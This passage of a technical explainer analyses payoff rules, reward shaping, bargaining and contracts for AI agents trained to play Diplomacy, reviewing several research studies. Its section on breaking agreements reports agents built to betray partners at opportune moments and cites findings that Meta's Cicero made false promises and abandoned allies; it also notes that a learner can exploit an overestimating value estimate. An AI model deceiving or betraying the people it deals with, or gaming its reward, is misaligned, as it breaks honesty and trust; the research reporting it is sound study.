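where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two players' payoffs and w is the weight on the other player. Psychologists call a person's weighting of their own and other people's outcomes their social value orientation. They often write it as an angle θ, giving weight cos θ to the person's own payoff and sin θ to the other's, which is equivalent to w = tan θ. An angle of zero is selfish, 45 degrees weights both players equally and a negative angle describes someone who wants the other player to do badly.

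Inequity aversion is a different idea, in which people dislike unequal results. The usual formula for two players is

rᵢ − α·max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β·max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where α measures how much the agent minds being behind and β how much it minds being ahead.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the two rewards differ. In the version in *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The table compares that player with an agent with w = 0.75 and another with α = 1 and β = 0.5.

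| What happens | Selfish reward | Reward with w = 0.75 | Inequity-averse reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1.75 | −1 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0 | −2.25 | −1.5 |
| Only this agent cooperates | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Both defect | −2 | −3.5 | −2 |

With w = 0.75, the agent prefers to cooperate whether its partner cooperates or defects. This holds for any w above 1/2, or an angle above about 27 degrees. But a selfish partner will defect and get 0, while the agent gets −3 in the original payoffs. The agent keeps cooperating because its own reward includes part of the partner's gain.

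The inequity-averse agent cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. This protects it from a partner that always defects, but two such agents can get stuck defecting against each other, because neither benefits from cooperating first. With these payoffs, β must exceed 1/3 for mutual cooperation to last.

Neither reward is safe to add without checking the total. Suppose the payoffs always add up to 1, and an agent gives weight w to the combined payoff of everyone else. Its reward is then

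rᵢ + w(1 − rᵢ) = (1 − w)rᵢ + w

and for any w below 1 it ranks the outcomes exactly as a selfish agent would. General concern for others has no effect in a fixed-total game because the others' gains are always the agent's losses.

Concern for one particular player does affect how an agent plays, possibly in a way the designer doesn't want. At 17-11-6 under draw-size scoring, suppose the second player gives weight w to the leader's payoff. The draw is then worth 1/3 + w/3 to the second player and letting the leader win is worth w, so the second player should let the leader win whenever w is above 1/2. The third player then loses its share of the draw.

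### Bargaining from the no-deal payoff

Enforced agreements leave each agent's goals alone. The agents still have to choose which agreement to make, and two players who could both gain from several different deals will often prefer different ones. The Nash bargaining solution is a standard way to choose. If the players would get d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ without a deal, it picks the deal with payoffs d₁ and d₂ that maximises

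(d₁ − d₁⁰)(d₂ − d₂⁰)

among the deals that leave neither player worse off.

The Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The players never choose a deal if another would be better for both. Measuring a player's payoff in different units doesn't change which deal they choose. If the possible deals treat the players symmetrically, both get the same payoff. The usual list also requires that removing a deal they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

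In the invented example below, England has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and France has 20%. The last column shows what happens if England's no-deal chance rises to 14% because Germany has also offered an alliance.

| Deal | England's chance | France's chance | Product when England's no-deal chance is 10% | Product when it is 14% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced attack | 20% | 25% | 0.0050 | 0.0030 |
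| Attack that favours France | 15% | 32% | 0.0060 | 0.0012 |
| Attack that favours England | 30% | 21% | 0.0020 | 0.0016 |

At first the solution is the attack that favours France. Once England has a better alternative, the solution becomes the balanced attack, even though the deals are the same. The attack that favours England would give the pair the highest combined chance, but France gains too little from it for the product to be large.

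The no-deal payoff is therefore as important as the deals. It is hard to estimate in a seven-player game because England's alternative to a deal with France is often a deal with another player, and the value of that deal depends on what the other player could get elsewhere.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, handled this by having each agent simulate the whole negotiation round. The agent first estimates what each pair of players would get if both chose their best orders without a deal. It then finds the best deal for every pair, raises each player's no-deal value if another partner offers more, and repeats the calculation. It changes the values gradually because the predicted partners could otherwise keep switching back and forth.

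### Agreeing on the next turn

Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind gave agents trained to play Diplomacy without messages two ways to make contracts. Each contract was between two players and restricted the orders each could give, for the next turn only.

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, peace was the only contract available. If two players both proposed it, neither could attack the other's units, enter the other's centres, or help anyone else do so. An agent decided whether to propose peace by simulating the next turn with and without the contract and comparing its chances of winning.

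The Propose-Choose protocol let players agree on exact orders for all their units. Each player could offer one contract to each of the others, and then chose one from those it had made or received. A contract took effect only if both players chose it, so a proposal that mostly benefited its proposer was likely to lose to another player's offer. To find good proposals, an agent sampled possible orders for both players and ranked them by its own expected payoff plus a fraction of the partner's. This ranking resembles the mixed reward above, but the agent's goal was still to win, and it considered the partner's payoff only to find an offer the partner might accept.

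When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents under Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game. Each comparison used 10,000 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

However, the ratio of 2.49 overstates how much negotiators gained. If it comes from games with six negotiators and one silent player, and win rates sum to 100%, each negotiator won about 15.6% of the time and the silent player 6.3%. Without negotiation, everyone would have averaged 14.3%, so each negotiator gained little more than one percentage point, while the silent player lost eight. If all seven could negotiate, the average would again be 14.3%.

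### Breaking agreements and punishing it

Agreements in Diplomacy are not binding, so Kramár and colleagues next allowed agents to break them. The simplest deviator accepted contracts and then chose its orders as if it had never signed. A more sophisticated one assumed its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best orders against the partner's. Both beat the honest negotiators, and the second won two to three times as often.

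The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped making agreements with anyone who had broken one. Others also punished the offender for the rest of the game by maximising

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's and α was set to 1. This is the mixed reward again with a negative weight, which applies only after a betrayal.

Refusing further deals greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. Punishing deviators worked better, and when most players were punishers, deviators won much less often than punishers did.

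A deviator could still do well by waiting for the right moment to betray. The researchers built one that kept its agreements until betrayal offered a large enough immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate. They tuned both thresholds against six punishing agents, with these results:

| Result for the tuned deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage in win rate over a punishing agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
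| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7% is tiny, roughly 14.5% of games against 14.2%. The deviator waited to betray until it was already in a strong position, so the 53% in the last row doesn't mean that betrayal made it four times as likely to win. Its behaviour still resembles that of people who keep their promises until one decisive late betrayal.

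Punishing a deviator also lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, and it helps the five other players, who give up nothing. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of punishers was close to an equilibrium but not in one, because its members could gain by breaking agreements themselves or by leaving the punishment to others. They suggested having the same agents play several games together, which would make a reputation for honesty more valuable. Repeated play would also make the prearranged draws described earlier easier to sustain, so the designer has to decide whether broken agreements or prearranged draws are the worse problem.

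The agents chose orders using networks that did not change during these experiments. Agents that kept learning might find ways around the punishment or stop punishing. The experiments show that a fixed group of punishers usually makes honesty advantageous, but not that learning agents would become punishers.

A designer also can't count on an agent to keep promises that hurt its chances of winning. Meta trained its Diplomacy agent Cicero, which negotiates with people in ordinary language, to be mostly honest. But *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and found that it made false promises and attacked allies once they were no longer useful for winning. A payoff rule that gives everything to a solo winner makes such betrayals worthwhile whenever the victim can't retaliate.

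If agreements are binding, agents only need to compare the possible deals with what they would get without one. If agreements aren't binding, each agent also has to consider whether its partner will still want to keep the deal when the time comes. Binding agreements work well for studying how agents find joint plans and compete for partners, but poorly for studying trust, because agents don't need to trust partners who can't break a deal.

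### Contracts that transfer reward

Some useful actions never earn a reward for the agent that takes them. *Get It in Writing*, by Christoffersen and colleagues, uses Cleanup, a game in which agents get a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only near a clean river and cleaning it earns nothing. The contracts that Hughes and colleagues studied commit agents to particular actions, so no selfish agent would sign one that required it to clean while others ate. Christoffersen and colleagues instead use a contract that rewards agents for cleaning.

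In such a formal contract, agents agree in advance to transfer reward among themselves depending on what happens. They can still choose any action, but the transfer is automatic. One agent proposes the contract, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts. The other agents receive whatever reward one agent gives up, so the contract itself doesn't change the total reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the players agree that anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5.

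| Players' actions | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| One cooperates, one defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Both should sign, since they expect −2 without the contract and −1 with it. Unlike the agent with the mixed reward, neither has to care about the other, and a selfish partner can't exploit them once the contract is in force.

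Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward if agents can see the full state of the game, a single agent proposes the contract, and the available contracts are varied enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. The proposer can also demand a transfer on signing, and it will demand everything the others gain from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could demand 1 point, which would leave the other player with −2, the same as without a contract, and give the proposer 0. The Nash bargaining solution would give both players −1. A designer can limit the size of transfers to protect weaker agents, but the limit may also rule out contracts that the group needs to reach the highest total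 payoff.

Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't reliably solve this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that some of the resulting equilibria fall short of the highest possible total payoff, because an agent can use its own contract to increase what it would get by rejecting another agent's.

The experiments used two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay and each car loses only 1, so the ambulance can give the cars enough reward to make letting it through worthwhile and still gain. Agents without contracts usually learned to behave selfishly, and letting them give each other reward without committing to it beforehand didn't solve the problem.

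Ordinary learning with contracts worked well in the simpler games but struggled in some of the complex ones, including Cleanup with four or eight agents. The agents had to judge contracts before they knew how they would behave under them. The researchers therefore first trained the agents to play under randomly chosen contracts, then taught them which ones to propose and accept. With this method, the total reward in the three complex games was at least as high as when a single program controlled all the agents, except in one two-agent game with enough apples for both. That program is an imperfect benchmark, because learning to control eight agents at once is itself hard. In the public goods game, where agents choose how much to invest for the group, the two-stage method did worse than the single program.

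The researchers also designed the contracts by hand, so an agent in Cleanup only had to choose the reward for removing each piece of rubbish. In Diplomacy, someone would have to decide which of an enormous number of possible actions a contract could reward. Welfare points would be easy to transfer, and a contract could take points from a player who rearms after a general agreement to disarm. If the penalty were larger than the gain from an attack, the other players wouldn't need to organise a counterattack.

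The theorem doesn't help in a constant-sum game, where every outcome already gives the group the highest possible total. Transfers would still change how the players behave. At 17-11-6, the leader could contract to share the payoff from a solo with the second player, which would make the defensive alliance much harder to maintain. A designer who adds formal contracts to such a game should therefore expect more coalitions against outsiders.

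### Whether it still tests the same skill

A Diplomacy player might object that Welfare Diplomacy is a different game, because nobody has to stop a leader from reaching 18 centres or judge when to accept a draw. An agent could score well among peaceful copies of itself and still be helpless against a good player of the original game, as GPT-4 was against the attacker. Mukobi and colleagues also concede that the variant has no community of skilled human players, so there is little expert play to learn from or compare agents with.

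They reply that standard Diplomacy isn't a good measure of cooperation either, because a player can win through tactics and betrayal. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) supports this with about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them through strategy, but it remained limited at persuasion and deception. A high win rate in standard Diplomacy therefore doesn't show that an agent negotiates well.

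The attacker's success also suggests that the two games have more in common than the objection implies. Its military skill came entirely from standard Diplomacy and was enough to beat agents that had cooperated successfully with each other. A good Welfare Diplomacy player needs to defend itself, recognise a betrayal and organise a response, all of which also matter in standard Diplomacy.

Mukobi and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents fought less in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game, capturing far fewer centres from each other. Part of the difference may come from how the models interpreted a prompt about welfare, and they fought less than people do even under the standard rules.

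The objection is right about agents meant to win ordinary Diplomacy. Those agents should train and compete under that game's payoffs. For agents meant to find joint gains, the general-sum version is the better test, but only if some opponents attack. If none do, an agent that has learned when to trust others scores the same as one that trusts everybody.

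## Turning the payoff rule into a training reward

A Diplomacy player with five units gives about 100 movement orders in ten game-years but receives the payoff only when the game ends. An agent that learns from the payoff alone must work out from one number which of those orders helped. A win might depend on an alliance made in the second year and very little on the next fifty orders. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and they call a reward that rarely arrives sparse. Team games make the problem harder. As *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the agents usually share one reward, so the learner must also work out which agents contributed to it.

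If a weak agent never wins, every game gives it the same reward and it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards for events that tend to come before success, such as capturing a centre. This practice, usually called reward shaping, can make learning much faster, but it can also change which endings the agent prefers.

### What a point per centre does

Paquette and colleagues' agent, DipNet, used one network to control all seven powers in self-play. Its reward was the average of two scores. For the first, a power gained one point for each centre it took and lost one point for each centre it lost. For the second, a solo winner received 34 points at the end of the game, or the members of a draw split the 34 points in proportion to their centre counts.

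Without discounting, a power that starts with three centres and loses the game with ten has gained seven, so its reward is (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If it instead survives to a draw with five centres, its reward is (2 + 5)/2, also 3.5. The final part alone would be 0 for the defeat and 5 for the draw.

More generally, a power that starts with s centres and finishes with c receives

c − s/2 for a draw, and (c − s)/2 for a defeat.

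A power that loses therefore earns as much as it would in a draw with half as many centres. If every centre has an owner, the rewards of all seven powers still add up to 23 however the game ends, so the game remains constant-sum. But the powers no longer rank the endings as they would under the proportional rule.

At 17-11-6, the second player still has good reason to resist the leader, because a draw is worth 9.5 and a defeat is worth at most 6.5, since the winner leaves only 16 centres for everyone else. Small powers have less reason to resist. At 16-16-2, the smallest player gets 0.5 for a draw and 1 for losing with five centres, so either rival could win its help by letting it take three more. The point per centre makes this deal attractive, which it would not be under a proportional rule that gives nothing for a defeat.

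The learning method also gave captures a more direct influence than the end of the game. Paquette and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which makes an order more likely if it led to more reward than a second network had predicted. They measured that reward by adding the actual rewards over the next 15 steps to the second network's estimate of all later rewards. A capture within those 15 steps counted directly, while the end of a long game counted only through the estimate. The team had already trained the second network to predict final rewards in human games, so early in self-play its estimates reflected how people finish games.

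### Shaping that keeps the ranking

In 1999, Ng and colleagues found a form of intermediate reward that doesn't change which strategy is best for a single agent. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every position a number. Moving from position s to position s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's discount factor. A move to a position with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and a move back costs about as much.

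The method works because the extra rewards cancel. Over a game of T steps they add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(final position) − Φ(starting position),

where the last term in the sum on the left is the reward at the final step. The starting position is the same whatever the agent does, so its potential can't affect any choice. The final position does depend on the agent's choices, so the designer must set the potential of every finished game to zero. The total is then the same for all endings.

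DipNet's reward fails this last condition. Without discounting, a point per centre gained or lost is the shaping reward for a potential equal to the number of centres, but the agent keeps those points when the game ends. To meet the condition, the designer would subtract the agent's final centre count at the end, before averaging the two parts of the reward. The table shows the effect for a power that starts with three centres.

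| Ending | Final part alone | DipNet's reward | Reward with the subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solo with 18 centres | 34 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| Draw with 11 | 11 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Draw with 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Defeat with 16 | 0 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Defeat with 10 | 0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Elimination | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With the subtraction, the agent still receives a point as soon as it captures a centre, but all defeats are equally bad and any draw is better than a defeat. The differences between endings are exactly half those in the final part.

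The second condition is that the shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the learner, as *SAT-MARL* (2020) points out. Suppose the learner's factor is 0.99 and the agent simply gains a point for capturing a centre and loses a point for losing one. Capturing a centre at step 10 and losing it at step 60 then earns 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, although the agent finishes with nothing extra. The correct formula also subtracts a small amount for each step that the agent holds the centre, which brings the total to zero. *SAT-MARL* itself used a factor of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of its experiments, and reports that the mismatch made little practical difference. It might matter more in Diplomacy, where an agent may hold centres for much longer before losing them.

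Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a version for general-sum games in which each player can have its own potential. The game with shaping has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. Any other form of intermediate reward changes the equilibria of at least one game, but not necessarily of every game, so the designer still has to check its effect on the game being trained. The table shows this check for DipNet.

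Preserving the equilibria is a weak guarantee when a game has many of them, because shaping can still change which one the agents reach. *SAT-MARL* notes that shaping can improve or worsen performance. In the chip game Gifting, discarding everything is an equilibrium, and it remains one under any correct shaping reward. The proofs also concern exact strategies, while Diplomacy agents use large neural networks that only approximate them.

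A designer who can't find a suitable potential has other options. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes methods that convert an arbitrary intermediate reward into potential-based form. It also describes a method that lowers the weight on the extra reward during training until it reaches zero. This would let a Diplomacy agent learn from captures at first and from the payoff rule alone by the end, although habits from the early stage might persist. *ARMS* (2026) automates the shaping and reports better results than either potential-based shaping or no shaping on several tasks with sparse rewards.

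### Cooperation after self-play

Self-play changed how DipNet cooperated but barely affected its overall rating. Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games with each version and counted the support orders given to another power's units. A support order is effective if it decided the attack or defence.

| Version | Share of support orders given to other powers | Share of those that were effective | Effective orders per 1,000 support orders |
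| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| After self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |
| Human no-press games | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |

After self-play, the agent offered support more often, but the share of that support that was effective fell by about half. The value in the last column, which combines the first two, fell by about a third.

The reward is one possible cause, because supporting an ally's attack uses up a unit's turn, while the ally gets the point for any centre it captures. The supporter gains only if the ally returns the favour or the attack weakens a common enemy. Paquette and colleagues instead point to the learning method, since simple methods of this type also fail to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A third possibility is that the imitation agent had copied human signalling habits, which broke down as one network changed the play of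 all seven powers at once.

No run changed only the reward, so the data can't separate these causes. Anthony and colleagues came closest to testing this. They also trained an agent with A2C, but gave it no points for captures. Its results against the imitation agent it started from improved for about three million steps and then declined. One of these agents scored 3.5% against six of DipNet's self-play agents, while one of DipNet's scored 17.0% against six of theirs. A player as strong as its six opponents would score 14.3%.

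The two agents also differed in their networks and other training details, so this doesn't show that points for captures help, only that removing them wasn't enough to make this learning method work well. A simple but expensive experiment would settle the question by training two copies that differ only in the intermediate reward and comparing their support orders.

### Learning from the final result

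Anthony and colleagues had much more success when they combined a reward for the final result with a short search. Their agents also started by imitating people. In each self-play position, the program sampled 16 sets of orders for a power and tried each against two samples of the opponents' possible orders. It chose the set that led to the best position according to a network that estimates the final reward. The researchers then trained new networks to imitate the chosen orders and predict how the games ended, and repeated the process.

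The search makes intermediate rewards less necessary because the agent can compare positions one turn ahead by their estimated final reward. The estimate should rise if capturing a centre improves the agent's prospects, and fall if the capture provokes an alliance against the agent. One copy of the strongest version scored 19.4% against six of DipNet's imitation agents, while one imitation agent scored 0.8% against six copies of the strongest version. Starting from human play probably helped a lot, since the agents didn't have to discover that support orders are useful.

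The payoff for a draw changed twice during the project. To train the first value estimate, the researchers relabelled drawn human games so that each of n survivors received 1/n. In self-play, a win scored 1, and in a draw each power received its share of the owned centres. In evaluation, the survivors at the 80-year limit again received equal shares. A draw for a power leading 17-11-6 was therefore worth 0.33 in the first estimate, 0.50 in self-play and 0.33 in evaluation.

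The self-play reward avoids DipNet's main fault, since it gives nothing to a power that loses to a solo. But if the designer wants the equal split, it gives a leader too much reason to protect a large draw. The mismatch may have had little effect on the reported scores, because games between strong and weak agents rarely go 80 years without a winner. It would matter more in games between equally strong agents.

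The new agents were also less peaceful than the ones they started from. Anthony and colleagues counted two powers as in conflict on a turn if either tried to enter a province the other occupied or a centre the other owned, or successfully helped someone else do so. They measured how often powers that were close enough to fight stayed out of conflict, using the first ten years of 1,000 self-play games for each network. This proportion fell with the new training method, but conflict on one turn still predicted conflict on the next as well as before. With A2C, both the proportion and the predictive strength fell.

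The new agents still cooperated, but they helped each other defend less and attack more. They gave less support to other powers' stationary units and more to their moves.

The self-play reward contained no points for captures, so the fall in peace shows that agents can become more aggressive without such points, but not that the payoff rule was responsible. Some of the peace in the human data may also have come from players who abandoned their online games, which left their units holding position every turn. One imitation network copied this so closely that in a few games it failed to beat random opponents before a 50-year limit. A network trained to win would stop doing this under almost any payoff rule.

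*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) limits this kind of drift by keeping the reward-maximising agent close to a network that imitates people, because self-play alone isn't enough for agents that must cooperate with humans.

### Discounting and time limits

The agents that Anthony and colleagues trained couldn't vote for a draw, so a deadlocked game might have gone on forever. The researchers let every self-play game run for at least two years, then gave it a 5% chance of ending in a draw each year. They wanted games to last about as long as human games and agents to have a reason to survive when they were unlikely to win.

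A random ending, much like discounting, makes a quick win more attractive than a slow one. A win that needs ten more years happens only if the game lasts that long, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But an ordinary discount factor only reduces the later reward, while a game that ends early still rewards each power for its centres.

Ordinary discounting also shrinks the final reward relative to intermediate ones. DipNet's paper doesn't give a discount factor, but suppose it was 0.99 for each of the five phases in a game-year. A solo after 20 years would then contribute 6.2 instead of 17 to the averaged reward, while a centre captured in the first year would contribute 0.48 instead of 0.5. The solo would be worth 13 times as much as that early capture, down from 34 times. A designer who lowers the discount factor to make learning more stable may therefore make the agent put more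 weight on capturing centres, even though the reward itself hasn't changed.

Since Diplomacy games end, the designer can set the factor to 1 and avoid the problem. But the learner must then estimate rewards from events far in the future, which vary more from game to game. If the designer needs a lower factor, it should be close enough to 1 that the agent still ranks a late solo above an early draw whenever the payoff rule does. For a draw worth 1/3 now and a certain solo 100 phases later, a factor of 0.99 is just high enough, because it discounts the solo to 0.37.

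A fixed time limit rewards betrayal in the final year, and a random ending removes most of that reward. Suppose a player can take one centre from an ally, who would take two back the next year. Under proportional scoring, the attack gains one centre in a known final year because the ally has no chance to respond. If the game instead has a 5% chance of ending each year, the attack gains one centre 5% of the time and causes a net loss of one 95% of the time, for an average loss of 0.9 centres.

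A random ending also suits what the agent can observe. The networks that Anthony and colleagues trained received the season but not the year, so they couldn't have prepared for a fixed deadline. The missing year hardly matters when the game has the same chance of ending every year after the second. Their evaluation games had a fixed limit, far longer than most training games. Only about 2% of self-play games would have lasted 80 years even if nobody ever won, so an agent in a deadlock that long is in a situation it has almost never met.

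### When only a solo pays

A designer can use the winner-takes-all payoff rule directly as the training reward, but it gives the agent very little to learn from. With the earlier mix of 40% solos and 60% three-way draws, an average player receives a reward in only 5.7% of its games, compared with 31% under draw-size scoring.

Winner-takes-all encourages gambles that can look reckless to a human observer. Suppose one plan gives a 10% chance of a solo win and otherwise leads to elimination, while another gives a 9% chance and otherwise leads to a three-way draw. An agent trained on winner-takes-all prefers the first plan, because elimination and a draw both score zero. Under draw-size scoring, the first plan is worth 0.10 and the second 0.39. The agent maximises its average reward under both rules and has no preference for risk itself.

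A power that can no longer win presents a harder problem because all its orders lead to a reward of zero. Its play may stay as it was before self-play, or drift at random as training on other positions changes the network.

Shaping doesn't solve this if it satisfies the end condition, because the agent's total reward in a lost position is still the same whatever it does. The designer has to change the payoff itself, at least in training. Even a small reward for a draw gives a doomed power a reason to resist the leader, and the centre shares that Anthony and colleagues gave as rewards in forced draws serve this purpose. Points for centres after a defeat would also give it an incentive, but they would again reward a strong second place.

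### Predicting the score instead

SearchBot has no self-play reward, so Gray and colleagues built the payoff rule into a network that predicts scores. They trained it on 46,148 games from webDiplomacy to imitate the players' orders and estimate each power's final sum-of-squares score from the current position. On each turn, SearchBot samples likely orders for every power and repeatedly adjusts its choice towards those that would have done better against the other powers' orders. It evaluates the results by using the network to play two or three movement phases ahead and then estimate the final scores.

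Changing the payoff rule takes relatively little work in this design, because the researchers could relabel the same games by draw size and retrain the estimate without new self-play. A flat draw value would need a further change, because the network forces the seven estimates to add up to 1. Relabelling also wouldn't change the imitated moves, which players chose under the rules of their own games. SearchBot would therefore value a draw differently but still predict its opponents' behaviour as before.

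Filtering human training data by final centres favours growth over survival, much as a reward for centres does, even though the training contains no reward. Paquette and colleagues trained their imitation agent only on powers that finished with at least seven centres, which removes many weak moves but also most examples of small powers fighting for a draw. Gray and colleagues object that a searching agent must be able to predict the moves of players who are going to lose. They instead kept all players with above-average overall ratings.

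SearchBot scored 26.6% in 116 games against people. Most of those games used draw-size scoring, although SearchBot was estimating sum-of-squares scores. The comparison with an average player is still fair, because seven players sharing one point average 14.3% under either rule. The standard error was 3.2 points, so SearchBot's advantage is too large to put down to luck. SearchBot also ranked 17th of 901 players under a rating system that adjusts for opponents' strength.

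The result is weaker evidence of how much the mismatch lowered SearchBot's score. SearchBot's draw votes also followed the wrong rule, and the researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so the same version of the agent didn't play all 116 games. Results for individual countries are too uncertain to settle the question, ranging from 38.0% as England to 14.6% as Turkey with standard errors of 7 to 10 points. A fair test would give two otherwise identical agents different score estimates and enter both in draw-size games.

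Two agents with the same score estimates can play very differently. Gray and colleagues built another program, BRBot, which used SearchBot's estimates but chose its moves as if every opponent would follow the imitation network. BRBot scored 67.3% against six DipNet imitators, while SearchBot scored 51.1%. SearchBot did better when the two programs met. One SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%, and one BRBot among six SearchBots scored 11.1%. BRBot's assumption helps it against predictable opponents and hurts it against an opponent that also searches. A designer who sees an agent play badly should therefore check its assumptions about the other players before changing its reward.

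Two leading human players also looked for weaknesses by playing alone against six copies of each agent, with 35 games per agent. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation network and 5.7% against SearchBot itself. All their points against SearchBot came from the five games they played as France. They always faced SearchBot last, so practice should have helped them against it. These games used sum-of-squares scoring, which matches SearchBot's estimate, so they don't show how well it would resist people who exploited its willingness to settle for the wrong draws.

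### Training language models to negotiate

When an agent uses a language model, its designer must choose which part of the agent to train with the reward. In many negotiating systems, a separate program chooses the strategy and the model only reads and writes the messages. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains the language model itself, so that it can negotiate without a separate strategy program. A verifiable reward can be calculated by a program from the result, such as the agreed price, without a person or another model judging the conversation.

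A reward that is easy to verify can still rank outcomes wrongly. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and receives 100 minus the price as its reward, or zero if there is no deal. Early in training it may reach few agreements, so the designer adds a bonus of 10 for any deal. The buyer now gets a higher reward for overpaying at 109 than for walking away. As with DipNet, the problem is that the agent keeps the bonus when the negotiation ends. A potential that rises as the two sides' offers get closer, and returns to zero at the end, would encourage progress without making a bad deal worthwhile.

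*DipLLM* (2025) trains a language model towards an equilibrium strategy for Diplomacy. It divides each turn into a sequence of decisions, one for each unit, because there are so many possible combinations of moves. It needed only 1.5% as much training data as Meta's Cicero. A method like this uses the payoffs to compute the equilibrium, so a designer who changes the payoff rule would have to compute new training targets.

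Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning directly on the game. GoodStartLabs' *Diplomacy RL* is a version of the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3 that learned to play France against six copies of another language model, Grok-4-fast. GoodStartLabs trained a small set of additional weights, without first showing the model examples of good play, and published the result after 25 updates.

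They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The model therefore learns only from differences in reward within a group, and learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward.

This makes winner-takes-all scoring especially wasteful. Suppose each attempt is a whole game and the model wins 5.7% of them, like the average player above. In a group of eight games, it has a 63% chance of winning none, and then it learns nothing from that group. Under draw-size scoring, with the same mix of results as before, the chance that all eight games score zero is about 5%. DipNet's reward would produce varied scores in nearly every group, but the model would learn to treat a defeat with ten centres as equal to a draw with five.

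Correct shaping can't help if GRPO gives each game a single total reward. All the games in a group start from the same position, so without discounting, the shaping rewards add the same amount to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. To benefit from shaping, the designer has to reward each turn separately, or start groups from positions in the middle of a game and score each game a few turns later by an estimate of its final payoff. The second method depends heavily on the estimate's accuracy, because an agent can learn to reach positions where the estimate is too high.

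The choice of opponents can distort the result as much as the reward does. A model that trains only against Grok-4-fast learns whatever works against that opponent. If Grok-4-fast trusts promises too readily, breaking them will earn a high reward, even under a payoff rule that would favour loyalty against more careful opponents. Training only as France is also limiting, because France is one of the stronger countries in human games. A designer who wants an agent to respond to the payoff rule, rather than to one opponent's habits or one country's position, should vary the opponents and the country during training.

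## Checking what equilibrium analysis can and cannot predict

A designer can predict fairly well how two agents with opposed interests will play by calculating the game's equilibria. This often fails with seven agents, even when the payoff rule is sound, the training reward ranks outcomes in the same way, and the learning algorithm works well.

### Two equally good plans

Suppose Germany holds Belgium and Holland with one unit each, and England and France want to drive it out. England has a fleet in the North Sea and France has an army in the Ruhr, and each can reach both provinces. England will attack and France will support, but they can't exchange messages. The support works only if France names the attack that England makes. The table gives invented chances of winning the game, with England's listed first.

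| | France supports an attack on Belgium | France supports an attack on Holland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England attacks Belgium | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.14, 0.14 |
| England attacks Holland | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.20 |

If both choose Belgium, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Both choosing Holland is another. In a third, worse equilibrium, each tosses its own coin, so they match half the time and average 0.17.

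Choosing between equilibria is known as the equilibrium selection problem, and a better payoff rule can't solve it here. Switching from draw-size to sum-of-squares scoring would change the numbers in the table, but if the two centres are equally useful, the payoffs for both successful plans would change by the same amount. A bigger reward for success makes matching more valuable but doesn't help either player decide which target to pick.

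*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that allies in Diplomacy often face such choices, including who should attack and who should support. People usually rely on a convention or talk it over. Language is itself a convention, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* uses it as the clearest example of the problem. Agents that developed their own language through self-play would almost certainly not speak English, however well they understood each other.

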